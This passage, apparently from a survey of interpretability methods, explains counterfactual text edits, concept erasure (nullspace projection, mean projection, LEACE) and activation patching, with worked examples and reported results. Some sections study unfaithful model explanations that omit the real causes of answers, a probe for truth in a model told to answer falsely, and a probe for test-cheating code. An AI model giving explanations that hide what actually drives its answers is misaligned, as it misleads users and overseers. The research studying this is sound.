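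Even the best methods could miss an effect that an auditor would care about. Work experience, education and race had the largest effects on GPT-4o's ratings of applicants. The best matching method ranked age third instead of race, and the method that used generated edits ranked socioeconomic status third.

### How much models respond to race, gender and age

Because LIBERTy provides the counterfactual texts, it can also measure the effects of concepts on a model directly. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the possible answers, then average over texts. They compare the results with the effect of each concept on the true outcome, which they know from the equations:

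| Dataset and concept | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | DeBERTa, trained on the data | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants, race | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Applicants, gender | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Applicants, age | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Nurses, race | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Nurses, gender | 0.59 | 0.23 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| Nurses, age | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 1.15 |

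Toker and colleagues conclude that commercial models respond less to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to. The results for rating applicants give this some support, since the effects were small even though the prompt told GPT-4o to use demographic as well as professional information.

However, GPT-4o was the only commercial model in the test, and race affected its predictions for nurses more than it affected the true outcome. The open-weight model Llama responded weakly to every concept in the nurse data, including department and seniority, so its low figures are not specific to demographics. Neither model had trained on these data, so there was no particular reason to expect either to reproduce the effects in Toker and colleagues' equations.

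These estimates are also total effects. In the applicant data, gender affects the true outcome only through mediators such as education and work experience. GPT-4o's 0.21 for gender could likewise come from the changes in education and experience that accompany a change in gender, so it does not show that GPT-4o responds to gender itself.

### Comparing a model's explanation with its behaviour

Input edits can also test the reasons a language model gives for its answers. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and personal qualities but never gender.

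Their general method has four steps:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and writes versions in which one concept has a different value or is missing.
2. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
3. The *causal effect* of a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers to the edited question and to the original. This is 0 if the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they move apart. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer.
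4. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two effects across the concepts in a question.

A question may contain only three or four concepts, so a correlation for one question alone would be unreliable. Matton and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that pools information across questions. They tested three models on 30 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and 30 from MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions. The scores below have 90% credible intervals in brackets:

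| Model | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model has the highest score on both, but the intervals overlap so much that this ranking could easily be wrong. The results for single concepts are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always replied that it could not tell and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the edit removed the men's wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help. The effect of wealth was 0.64, yet GPT-4o never gave wealth as a reason in its explanations. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model not to choose when a question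 mentions social identity.

In a medical question about a patient with anorexia, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, at 0.32. The model's explanations never mentioned her mental state but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

A single score can obscure what a model's explanations leave out. GPT-3.5 had a higher score than GPT-4o, but its explanations more often left out the influence of social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the influence of safety training. Matton and colleagues point out that leaving out social bias could be more harmful. The score also means little when no concept in the question has much effect. In the bake-sale question, all three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude, so there were almost no differences to correlate with its explanations. Its score was 0.45, with an interval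 from −0.18 to 1.00.

### Edits that change too much or too little

All these results depend on the edits working as intended. Matton and colleagues checked 50 edited questions from each benchmark by hand and found faults in 6% of the social bias sample and 10% of the medical sample. In one question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets and a White woman asks about prices, and the model has to guess who was buying drugs. The edit was meant to swap only the races, but it also swapped the genders, producing a White woman who fidgets and a Black man who asks about prices. If the model's answer changed, it would be unclear which swap caused the change.

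Other edits changed too little. One removed the word "man" from a patient's description but left "he" in a later sentence. Even a complete deletion can fail if the model can infer the missing fact. The patient with anorexia also refuses meals and calls herself fat, so deleting the diagnosis may have little effect on the answer even if the model relies on it. Replacing a value is safer, because the new value contradicts what the model would otherwise infer. Matton and colleagues plan to try another possible remedy, which is to change several related concepts together.

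LIBERTy's texts have a similar weakness. When people read the job applications, they could find or infer only 84.7% of the concept values that GPT-4o was supposed to include, compared with 97.9% for the nurses' interviews and 100% for the medical posts. If a changed value is missing from the text, the model being studied cannot respond to it, and the measured effect will be too small.

If the causal graph is wrong, an edit can also be wrong even when it does what the researcher intended. If the graph for the patient's message had no arrow from cough to sore throat, the editor would hold the sore throat fixed and report the direct effect of the cough as its total effect. The model's outputs would not reveal the mistake. Gat and colleagues expect an expert in the subject to supply the graph, and they argue that every method of causal estimation needs one. However, to estimate only the direct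 effect on a model, the researcher must know which other concepts the text expresses, so as to leave them unchanged, but not how those concepts affect one another in the world.

### An effect of the input does not locate a feature

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes explanations of how inputs or concepts affect a model's output from explanations of the model's internal parts. Editing the text gives the first kind. It can show that a model rates a review higher because it calls the waiter friendly, but not which feature inside the model was responsible. The first kind may be all that an applicant, a customer or a regulator needs.

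Suppose a network stores service twice, in coordinates *b* and *d*, and outputs *d*. Changing the waiter in the input from rude to friendly changes both coordinates, and the output goes from 0 to 1. A probe can also read service perfectly from *b*. Flipping *b* alone would not change the output, but someone who had only these two results might conclude that the network uses *b*. To find out which coordinate the network uses, a researcher has to intervene on the activations.

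## Removing a concept from the model's activations

Flipping a coordinate, as in the restaurant network, requires knowing which coordinate stands for the concept. Nobody knows this beforehand in a real network, but a probe can find directions that carry information about the concept. Researchers can then delete those directions, which is called *erasure*. If the model was using the deleted information, its output should change, so if the output stays the same, the model probably was not using it.

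Both inferences can fail. Deleting only some of the information about a concept may leave the output unchanged even though the model uses the concept, and deleting other information along with it may change the output even though the model doesn't use the concept. Barez and colleagues therefore list a "surgical" erasure procedure among the assumptions of such tests, and the main methods differ in how closely they meet this assumption.

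### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method that is still popular. For a concept with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations. Its weights form a vector *w*, which we scale to length 1.
2. Replace each activation vector *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*. This subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *w*, so the probe now gives every input the same score.
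3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors. It has to find a different direction, because nothing is left along *w*.
4. Repeat until no new probe beats guessing the most common value.

*Iterative nullspace projection* is named after the probe's *nullspace*, the set of vectors that the probe scores as zero, ignoring any constant term. One round is rarely enough because several directions usually carry some of the same information. If the concept has more than two values, each round removes one direction per value.

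Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to erase gender from GloVe word vectors. Before erasure, a linear classifier could distinguish male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still scored 85.0%. The method had removed only the information that a linear classifier can use.

Stopping after one round of removal is worse, because *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that a new probe can still detect the concept after a single probe direction is deleted. The effect of such a deletion on the output therefore can't show whether the model needs the concept.

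### Erasing one of two correlated concepts

Continuing until every probe fails has its own cost, as the restaurant network shows. Its output copies *a* (food) and ignores *b* (service), and the two agree on 90 of 100 reviews. Suppose we try to erase service:

1. The first probe puts all its weight on *b*, so the first round deletes *b*. No output changes, which correctly suggests that the network does not use service.
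2. A second probe can still predict service from *a*, with 90% accuracy. Guessing would be right only 50% of the time, so the procedure continues and deletes *a*.
3. Nothing is left, and the network gives every review the same output. We would wrongly conclude that it had relied on service.

The procedure worked as intended, since no linear probe can now predict service from the activations. But because food predicts service, the procedure had to remove information about food too.

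Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that even the first round can do damage. They consider a concept that has its own coordinates, from which a linear probe could predict it perfectly. Many probes are trained to find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. If a correlated feature helps separate the cases nearest the boundary, giving that feature some weight widens the gap. The probe's direction then tilts slightly toward the correlated feature, and projecting out that direction mixes the feature with the concept.

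They also tried the method on classifiers that should not have been using the concept. They trained one to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, using data in which the presence of negation words such as "never" did not vary, and then erased negation. The classifier ended up guessing when negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure, but not when they were uncorrelated. As with the models trained only on past-tense sentences, this training doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignored negation. But its use of negation would not easily explain why the damage depended on that correlation.

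In an artificial task, Kumar and colleagues could also change the concept in the text and measure the effect directly. In one case, once erasure had begun to lower the classifier's accuracy, changing the concept shifted its predicted probabilities by about 25%. This was a larger shift than before the erasure, so trying to remove the concept had made the classifier depend on it more.

### Mean projection and LEACE

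*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) uses a gentler method called *mean projection*. It averages the activation vectors of the inputs that have the concept, does the same for those that lack it, and projects out only the difference between the two averages. On the GloVe vectors, one projection was enough to stop linear classifiers from detecting the concept, whereas nullspace projection took 10 to 15. Adding random projections to mean projection reproduced the other effects of nullspace projection on the word vectors, so the later rounds of nullspace projection may delete information more or less at random. A few extreme vectors can shift an average, however, and make mean projection remove a poor direction.

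Making the averages equal works because of a theorem that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE*. No linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept. "Better" here means a lower average loss, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy. The "if" part takes three steps:

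1. Take any linear predictor. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss on the inputs with a given value is at least what it would be if we replaced each of their vectors with their average.
2. If the averages are all equal, this replacement leads to the same prediction for every input.
3. The predictor therefore does no better than some constant guess.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the smallest edit of its kind that makes the averages equal, measured by the mean squared distance between the old and new vectors. Its formula is

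r(*h*) = *h* − W⁺PW(*h* − μ)

where μ is the average activation vector. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from *h*.

In the restaurant network, the average of (*a*, *b*) is (0.9, 1) for good service and (0.1, 0) for poor service. The averages differ in food as well as service, so both methods have to alter *a*. LEACE sets *b* to 0.5 and replaces *a* with *a* − 0.8(*b* − 0.5):

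| Review | *a* before | *a* after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Good food, good service | 1 | 0.6 |
| Good food, poor service | 1 | 1.4 |
| Poor food, good service | 0 | −0.4 |
| Poor food, poor service | 0 | 0.4 |

If the network classifies a review as positive whenever *a* is above 0.5, none of its verdicts change, and we would correctly conclude that they do not depend on service. But the number that the network copies changes on every review. A smaller edit makes the false alarm less likely but does not rule it out.

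The verdicts also still match the service on 90 of the 100 reviews, even though LEACE has erased service. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about average loss, not the number of correct guesses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly warns that even when averages are equal, a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the inputs.

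Removing one concept can also weaken another because their directions overlap, whether or not the concepts are correlated in the data. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the formula for a single projection, which leaves the other direction with √(1 − ρ²) of its length, where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. For example, a cosine of 0.8 leaves 60% of the length.

### Amnesic probing on BERT

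In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used nullspace projection to find out which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased a property from the output of BERT's last layer, passed the edited vectors to the part of the model that predicts the word at each position, and compared the accuracy of its predictions before and after the erasure. In the main experiment, the word to be predicted was visible in the input, so accuracy before the erasure was high, at 94%.

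They added two controls. In the first, they deleted the same number of random directions to measure how much damage any deletion of that size would do. In the second, they gave the model back the correct value of the property and fine-tuned the prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property could explain the damage.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After random deletion (%) | After giving the property back (%) |
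|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The clearest contrast is between phrase boundaries and coarse part of speech, which distinguishes only broad classes such as nouns and verbs. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing this information did not hurt word prediction. Erasing coarse part of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while erasing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%.

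The kinds of mistakes BERT made also suggest that the erasure removed the intended information. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word masked, so that BERT had to infer it from context. After they erased part of speech, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences the model replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say", as a model without part-of-speech information might well do.

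The main experiment shows only that BERT's final step does not need phrase boundaries when the word is unmasked. When the word was masked, erasing information about where a phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing information about where it ends lowered accuracy to 56.2%. Random deletion lowered it by at most 0.4 points. These effects are small, but they are in the direction one would expect if BERT did use phrase boundaries. Erasing phrase boundaries from the middle layers also did more harm than erasing them from most other layers.

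The experiment shows very little about dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role in its sentence. Erasing these labels deleted 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activation vectors. Accuracy fell by 87 points, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it by 82. Giving the labels back raised accuracy only to 74%, so the erasure had clearly deleted much other information.

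Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance for word prediction (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.87). But this figure is based on only six properties, and with so few, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It also depends heavily on dependency labels, which had the lowest probe accuracy and whose removal caused the largest drop in word-prediction accuracy. Without them, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop is 0.6. With all six properties, but counting only the drop beyond what random deletion causes, it is about 0.58.

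We therefore can't infer from the data whether easily decoded properties tend to be more important. But the phrase boundaries alone are a counterexample to the claim that a model must use a property at the point where it can be decoded.

### Repeating the test with smaller edits

In June 2025, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for three of the six properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Nullspace projection now deleted 779, 765 and 240 directions. Mean projection and LEACE deleted one per label, or 41, 45 and 12. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after erasure and, in brackets, after deleting the same number of random directions. Accuracy before erasure was again 94.1%.

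| Method | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For two of the three properties, random deletion did more damage than nullspace projection, so by Elazar and colleagues' rule there was no evidence that BERT used either one. Erasing a property with mean projection or LEACE always did more damage than random deletion.

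However, the random control for nullspace projection deleted more information than nullspace projection itself did. A vector with 768 entries can't have 779 independent directions, so deleting 779 random ones deletes everything. The remaining 4.7% accuracy is presumably what the model gets by predicting the same word every time. The directions that nullspace projection found must overlap. In the masked version of the experiment, deleting 738 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions in the activations by only 425. A test that deletes this much can't show whether dependency labels are less important than random information.

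The choice of method also changes how important a property appears. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points in the original study, 21 in the repeat, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. The smaller figures are probably closer to the effect of part of speech alone, because these methods delete less other information. Adding the property back restored accuracy to about 97% for all three properties with mean projection and LEACE, but only to 87% for dependency labels with nullspace projection.

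Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run for each result. They could not get the data for named entities or phrase boundaries, so they did not re-test the best-known finding. Excessive deletion is less of a concern for phrase boundaries, because erasing them required removing at most 36 directions, and deleting random directions did almost no harm.

The choice of erasure method can change which layer seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time, nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did the most at layer 11. Nullspace projection had deleted 360 dimensions, and LEACE had deleted 17.

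Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to erase part of speech from every layer of seven larger models. In the smallest LLaMA model, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method raised it to 3.24, and they point out that anyone using only that method would have overestimated the effect.

Even the LEACE figures may be too high. In three of the four Pythia models, the error after erasure was above 2.66, the error from predicting words by their frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than that.

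### Information that linear erasure leaves behind

Nullspace projection, mean projection and LEACE remove only linear information, but later layers of a network can also use non-linear information. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, then trained probes on the layers after it. When the input words were not masked, these probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than without the erasure. So if erasing a concept from an early layer leaves the output unchanged, later layers may have recovered the concept.

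Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (*MANCE*, 2026) measured how much of a concept remains in recent models after erasure. They erased gender, sycophancy or safety from the middle layer of 13 language models and trained a new non-linear probe each time. On average, the probe still beat guessing by 18 to 19 points after LEACE and by about 14 after nullspace projection.

Avitan and colleagues' own method also trains a non-linear probe. It shifts each activation vector to weaken the probe's prediction, but only along directions in which nearby activations from ordinary inputs vary, periodically retraining the probe as it goes. The best version left almost nothing of the concept for a new probe to detect, while accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when erasing gender, fell by at most 3 points in 37 of the 39 cases. They caution that these results hold for the probes and control concepts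 they chose. They also did not test how the erasure affected the models' outputs, which a claim about use would require.

More complete erasure does not solve the problem of correlated concepts, and can make it worse. After LEACE, the restaurant network's verdicts still followed the food. If we removed *all* information about service, the verdicts would have to be statistically independent of service. Because food and service agree on 90 of the 100 reviews, the verdicts could then match the food on at most 60. Perfect erasure would damage the network's verdicts even though the network never used service.

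### The features behind a truth probe

The direction a probe finds may not be the right one to edit. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models, from the one that best separates two classes to the difference between the classes' average activations. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that changed the model's behaviour most was closer to the difference between the averages than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

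A direction can have a larger effect on behaviour without isolating the concept better. In the restaurant network, the best probe for service has direction (0, 1), and the difference between the averages has direction (0.8, 1). Adding (0.8, 1) to the activations changes the output only because it raises the value for food.

Tiwari and colleagues looked more closely at what a probe's direction contains. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true, and took a probe for truth at layer 20. A sparse autoencoder split the activations there into 16,384 features, which they ranked in two ways:

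- by how closely the feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights
- by how sensitive the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False" was to a small change in the feature

The two lists overlap by only about 12%, but chance would have produced an overlap of less than 1% among the top 100 features. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. By comparison, removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

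Part of this gap comes from how the researchers formed the groups. They chose the shared features partly for their influence on the output and excluded such features from the probe-only group. When they ranked the features on half of the data and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

Choosing features for their influence can't be the whole explanation, because removing the 16 most influential features on the second list flipped only 5.4% of answers. That list ranks features by the effect of a small change to each one. If a feature is barely active, there is little to remove, even if the output is very sensitive to it.

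The probe was also more informative than the comparison suggests. Removing its whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. Tiwari and colleagues then chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score, without using the model's output. A feature's contribution depends on how active it is as well as on its alignment with the probe. Removing these 16 features flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 12.1% for 16 shared features. Ranking features by the probe's weights alone worked badly.

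These features pushed the model towards saying "True", whether or not that was correct. In one test of 800 statements, removing them flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The flips therefore do not show that the features hold the model's knowledge of what is true. Removing more features did not always have a larger effect. The share of flipped answers reached 31% with 96 shared features removed, then dropped to 10% with 126, because the last ones pushed it towards "False".

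All these results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder. Tiwari and colleagues tried a second case, a probe for code that cheats on its tests, but the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing features from the reconstruction changed the probe's predictions on that reconstruction, but barely affected its predictions on the real activations.

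## Replacing a feature's value during the computation

Erasing a concept tests whether a model uses it but doesn't show how, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. Replacing a feature's value allows a more specific prediction than whether the output will change. A hypothesis about what the feature stands for and what the model does with it implies one particular new output, and any other output counts against the hypothesis.

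### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs their sum. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use this example to explain the method. Their hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result in some part of its activations, L, and then adds the third number. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on the *base* input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6, and L should hold 3.
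2. Run it on the *source* input, (4, 5, 6). It outputs 15, and L should hold 9. Record the activations at L.
3. Run the base input again, but when the computation reaches L, replace the activations there with the recorded ones.
4. Let the network finish. If the hypothesis is right, it should compute 9 + 3 and output 12.

This is an *interchange intervention*. Many researchers call it *activation patching*, though some also use that name for other changes to activations. The number 12 isn't the correct answer to either input, so the network is unlikely to produce it just because the swap damaged something.

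One successful swap still leaves several hypotheses open. The table shows what the network should output if L holds different things, for this pair of inputs and for a pair from a blog post by the Stanford AI Lab:

| What L holds | (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) into (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 9 |
| The first number | 9 | 12 |
| The first plus the second | 12 | 14 |
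| The second plus the third | 12 | 12 |
| The first plus the third | 12 | 13 |
| All three | 15 | 15 |

In the first pair, every source number is 3 larger than the base number it replaces, so an output of 12 shows only that L carries two of the three numbers. In the second pair, an output of 14 shows that they are the first two. But neither result shows whether L holds the sum of those two numbers or stores them separately, since the later steps would produce the same total either way. To find out, researchers would have to swap smaller parts of L and see whether one of them carries the first number alone.

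*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It tests five hypotheses about each layer: that the layer has added nothing yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Anyone with a network's weights can compute the effect of any change to it, but a list of such effects would mean nothing to a human reader. Causal abstraction, the framework that Geiger and colleagues develop, defines when a simple algorithm is an accurate summary of them. It needs three things:

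- A *high-level causal model*, which is an algorithm whose variables people can name. In the example, S = x + y, and the output is S + z.
- A *mapping*, which assigns each variable to a part of the network and translates the activations there into values of the variable. Here it assigns S to L.
- A set of interventions to try on both the network and the algorithm.

Let N be the network, A the algorithm, *i* an intervention on the network, and τ the translation. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

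τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention *i* in the set. In words, we can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate first and make the matching intervention on the algorithm, and we will get the same answer.

Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source inputs are always the same, a swap changes nothing, and this measure is the share of ordinary inputs on which the two agree. Using different inputs makes the test harder, because the algorithm must also predict the network's output after a swap changes an intermediate step.

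The restaurant network, whose output copies *a* (food) and ignores *b* (service), shows how much harder the test can be. Take the false hypothesis that the network copies service, and map service to *b*. This algorithm predicts the output correctly on 90 of the 100 reviews. Now swap *b* between every possible pair of reviews:

- In half of the swaps, the two reviews have the same value of *b*, so nothing changes. The algorithm is right 90% of the time.
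- In the other half, the algorithm predicts that the output will change, but it never does. The algorithm is right only 10% of the time, on reviews where it had been wrong before the swap.

The accuracy is therefore 50%. Mapping food to *a* gives 100%. The calculation also shows that swaps that should change nothing can hide a failure, because an algorithm can score well on them by matching ordinary behaviour. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues focused their 2021 experiments on swaps for which the algorithm predicts a new output.

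In those experiments, BERT learned to judge the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", reaching 88% accuracy on difficult test pairs. The aim was to find where BERT computes the relation between the two sentences' objects and uses it to answer. Probes could read this relation at nearly every location tested, and subtracting their scores on a control task did not qualitatively change the result. Swaps worked at only a few locations. The best was in the fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object, and even there the algorithm matched BERT on only some of the examples.

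An average can be the wrong summary if rare failures matter. For example, an accuracy of 98% would not be reassuring if the other 2% included every case in which the system acted dangerously. Geiger and colleagues leave open which interventions to test, how to compare the two outputs, and how to combine the results, so someone checking a safety-critical system might report the largest error over all swaps instead.

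### Finding the part to swap

A variable may not have neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that outputs "true" only if its inputs p and q are both 1. Each of its two hidden neurons mixes the inputs:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1, giving a total of 1.88. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Giving the base the source's value of p should change the output from false to true. But if we copy h₁ from the source, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays false. We might wrongly conclude that the network does not use p.

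The swap failed because p is spread across both neurons. If we rotate the coordinates by 20 degrees, the first new coordinate equals p and the second equals q. Copying the first new coordinate from the source and rotating back gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. The total is then 1.88, and the output is true.

In a real layer nobody knows the right rotation, so *distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns one:

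1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions to assign to each variable.
2. Start with any rotation of the layer's coordinates.
3. For many pairs of inputs, rotate both activation vectors, copy the chosen dimensions from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the outputs with those that the algorithm predicts, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

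The network's own weights stay fixed. If the variable has one dimension, with direction *d* (scaled to length 1), step 3 replaces the base activations with

*h*_base + [*d*·(*h*_source − *h*_base)]*d*

which changes only the part of the vector that lies along *d*. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) accordingly describes DAS as a form of activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates.

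DAS can find structure that searches over neurons miss. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to output true if two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, as in (A, A, B, B) or (A, B, C, D). The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With 16 neurons per layer, DAS mapped this algorithm to the first layer with 100% interchange accuracy, while none of the mappings they tried to groups of neurons exceeded 73%. An algorithm that stores only the first object also solves the task, but it scored about 50%. These figures come from the inputs on which DAS learned the rotation, so they may be higher than on new inputs.

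Even perfect accuracy can leave it unclear what a feature represents. The same researchers studied a BERT model that predicts whether replacing one word, such as "taxi" with "car", preserves the truth of a sentence. DAS found a part of the ninth layer that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with 100% accuracy. A second search then split this part into two smaller parts that held the words themselves, with 97% to 98% accuracy. So the original part apparently stores the two words, and BERT compares them later, much as L might store two numbers without adding them. The network that compares pairs of objects passed this test, because the researchers could not find the first object's identity inside the part that held the first pair's equality.

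DAS can also separate algorithms that always give the same answers. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended it to learn the number of dimensions as well, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told the model to say yes only if an item cost between, say, $1.30 and $8.55. They tested four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly:

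- check whether the price is above the lower limit, then use the result in the final answer
- check the lower and upper limits separately, then combine the results
- measure the distance from the middle of the range
- store the whole range as one variable and compare the price with it at the end

Alpaca was right 85% of the time. For the two algorithms that check limits, interchange accuracy was at least that high at the best locations. For the other two, it peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca checks the limits. This inference is only as reliable as the mapping behind it, since a search with too much freedom can find a match even when the model does not use the algorithm.

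### From Texas to California

Interchange interventions start from a proposed algorithm. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the steps that Claude Haiku 3.5 takes on particular prompts, then tested those steps by replacing features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or relied on a memorised direct link from Dallas to Austin.

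To find candidate steps, the researchers trained a *replacement model*, which imitates some of Haiku's layers using 30 million features. Each feature is active on only a small share of inputs, which makes it easier to name. The researchers then graphed how these features influenced one another on the prompt. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku.

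They first tested it by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the features for saying a capital mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressing the "Texas" features and activating the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

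If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing an intermediate "Texas" feature should not have made it answer with the capital of California. The result is good evidence that the "Texas" step affects the answer, but it doesn't rule out the memorised link. Lindsey and colleagues report that Haiku uses both routes on this prompt.

Haiku produced the answer, although the features came from the replacement model. Šekrst and Geld argue that this makes the test partly independent of the replacement model, because a replacement model that misrepresented Haiku would tend to predict effects that Haiku does not show. They add that this reduces the problem but does not remove it. The answer "Sacramento" shows that changing Haiku's activations in this way has the effect of replacing Texas with California, but not that Haiku itself divides its activations into the same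 features.

Lindsey and colleagues also chose how strongly to suppress one group of features and activate the other, whereas an interchange intervention copies values that the network has computed. Some swaps to places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, which may mean that those features fit less naturally into the computation. The researchers selected this example from their successes, and they say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

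### Probing and swapping in a network that counts

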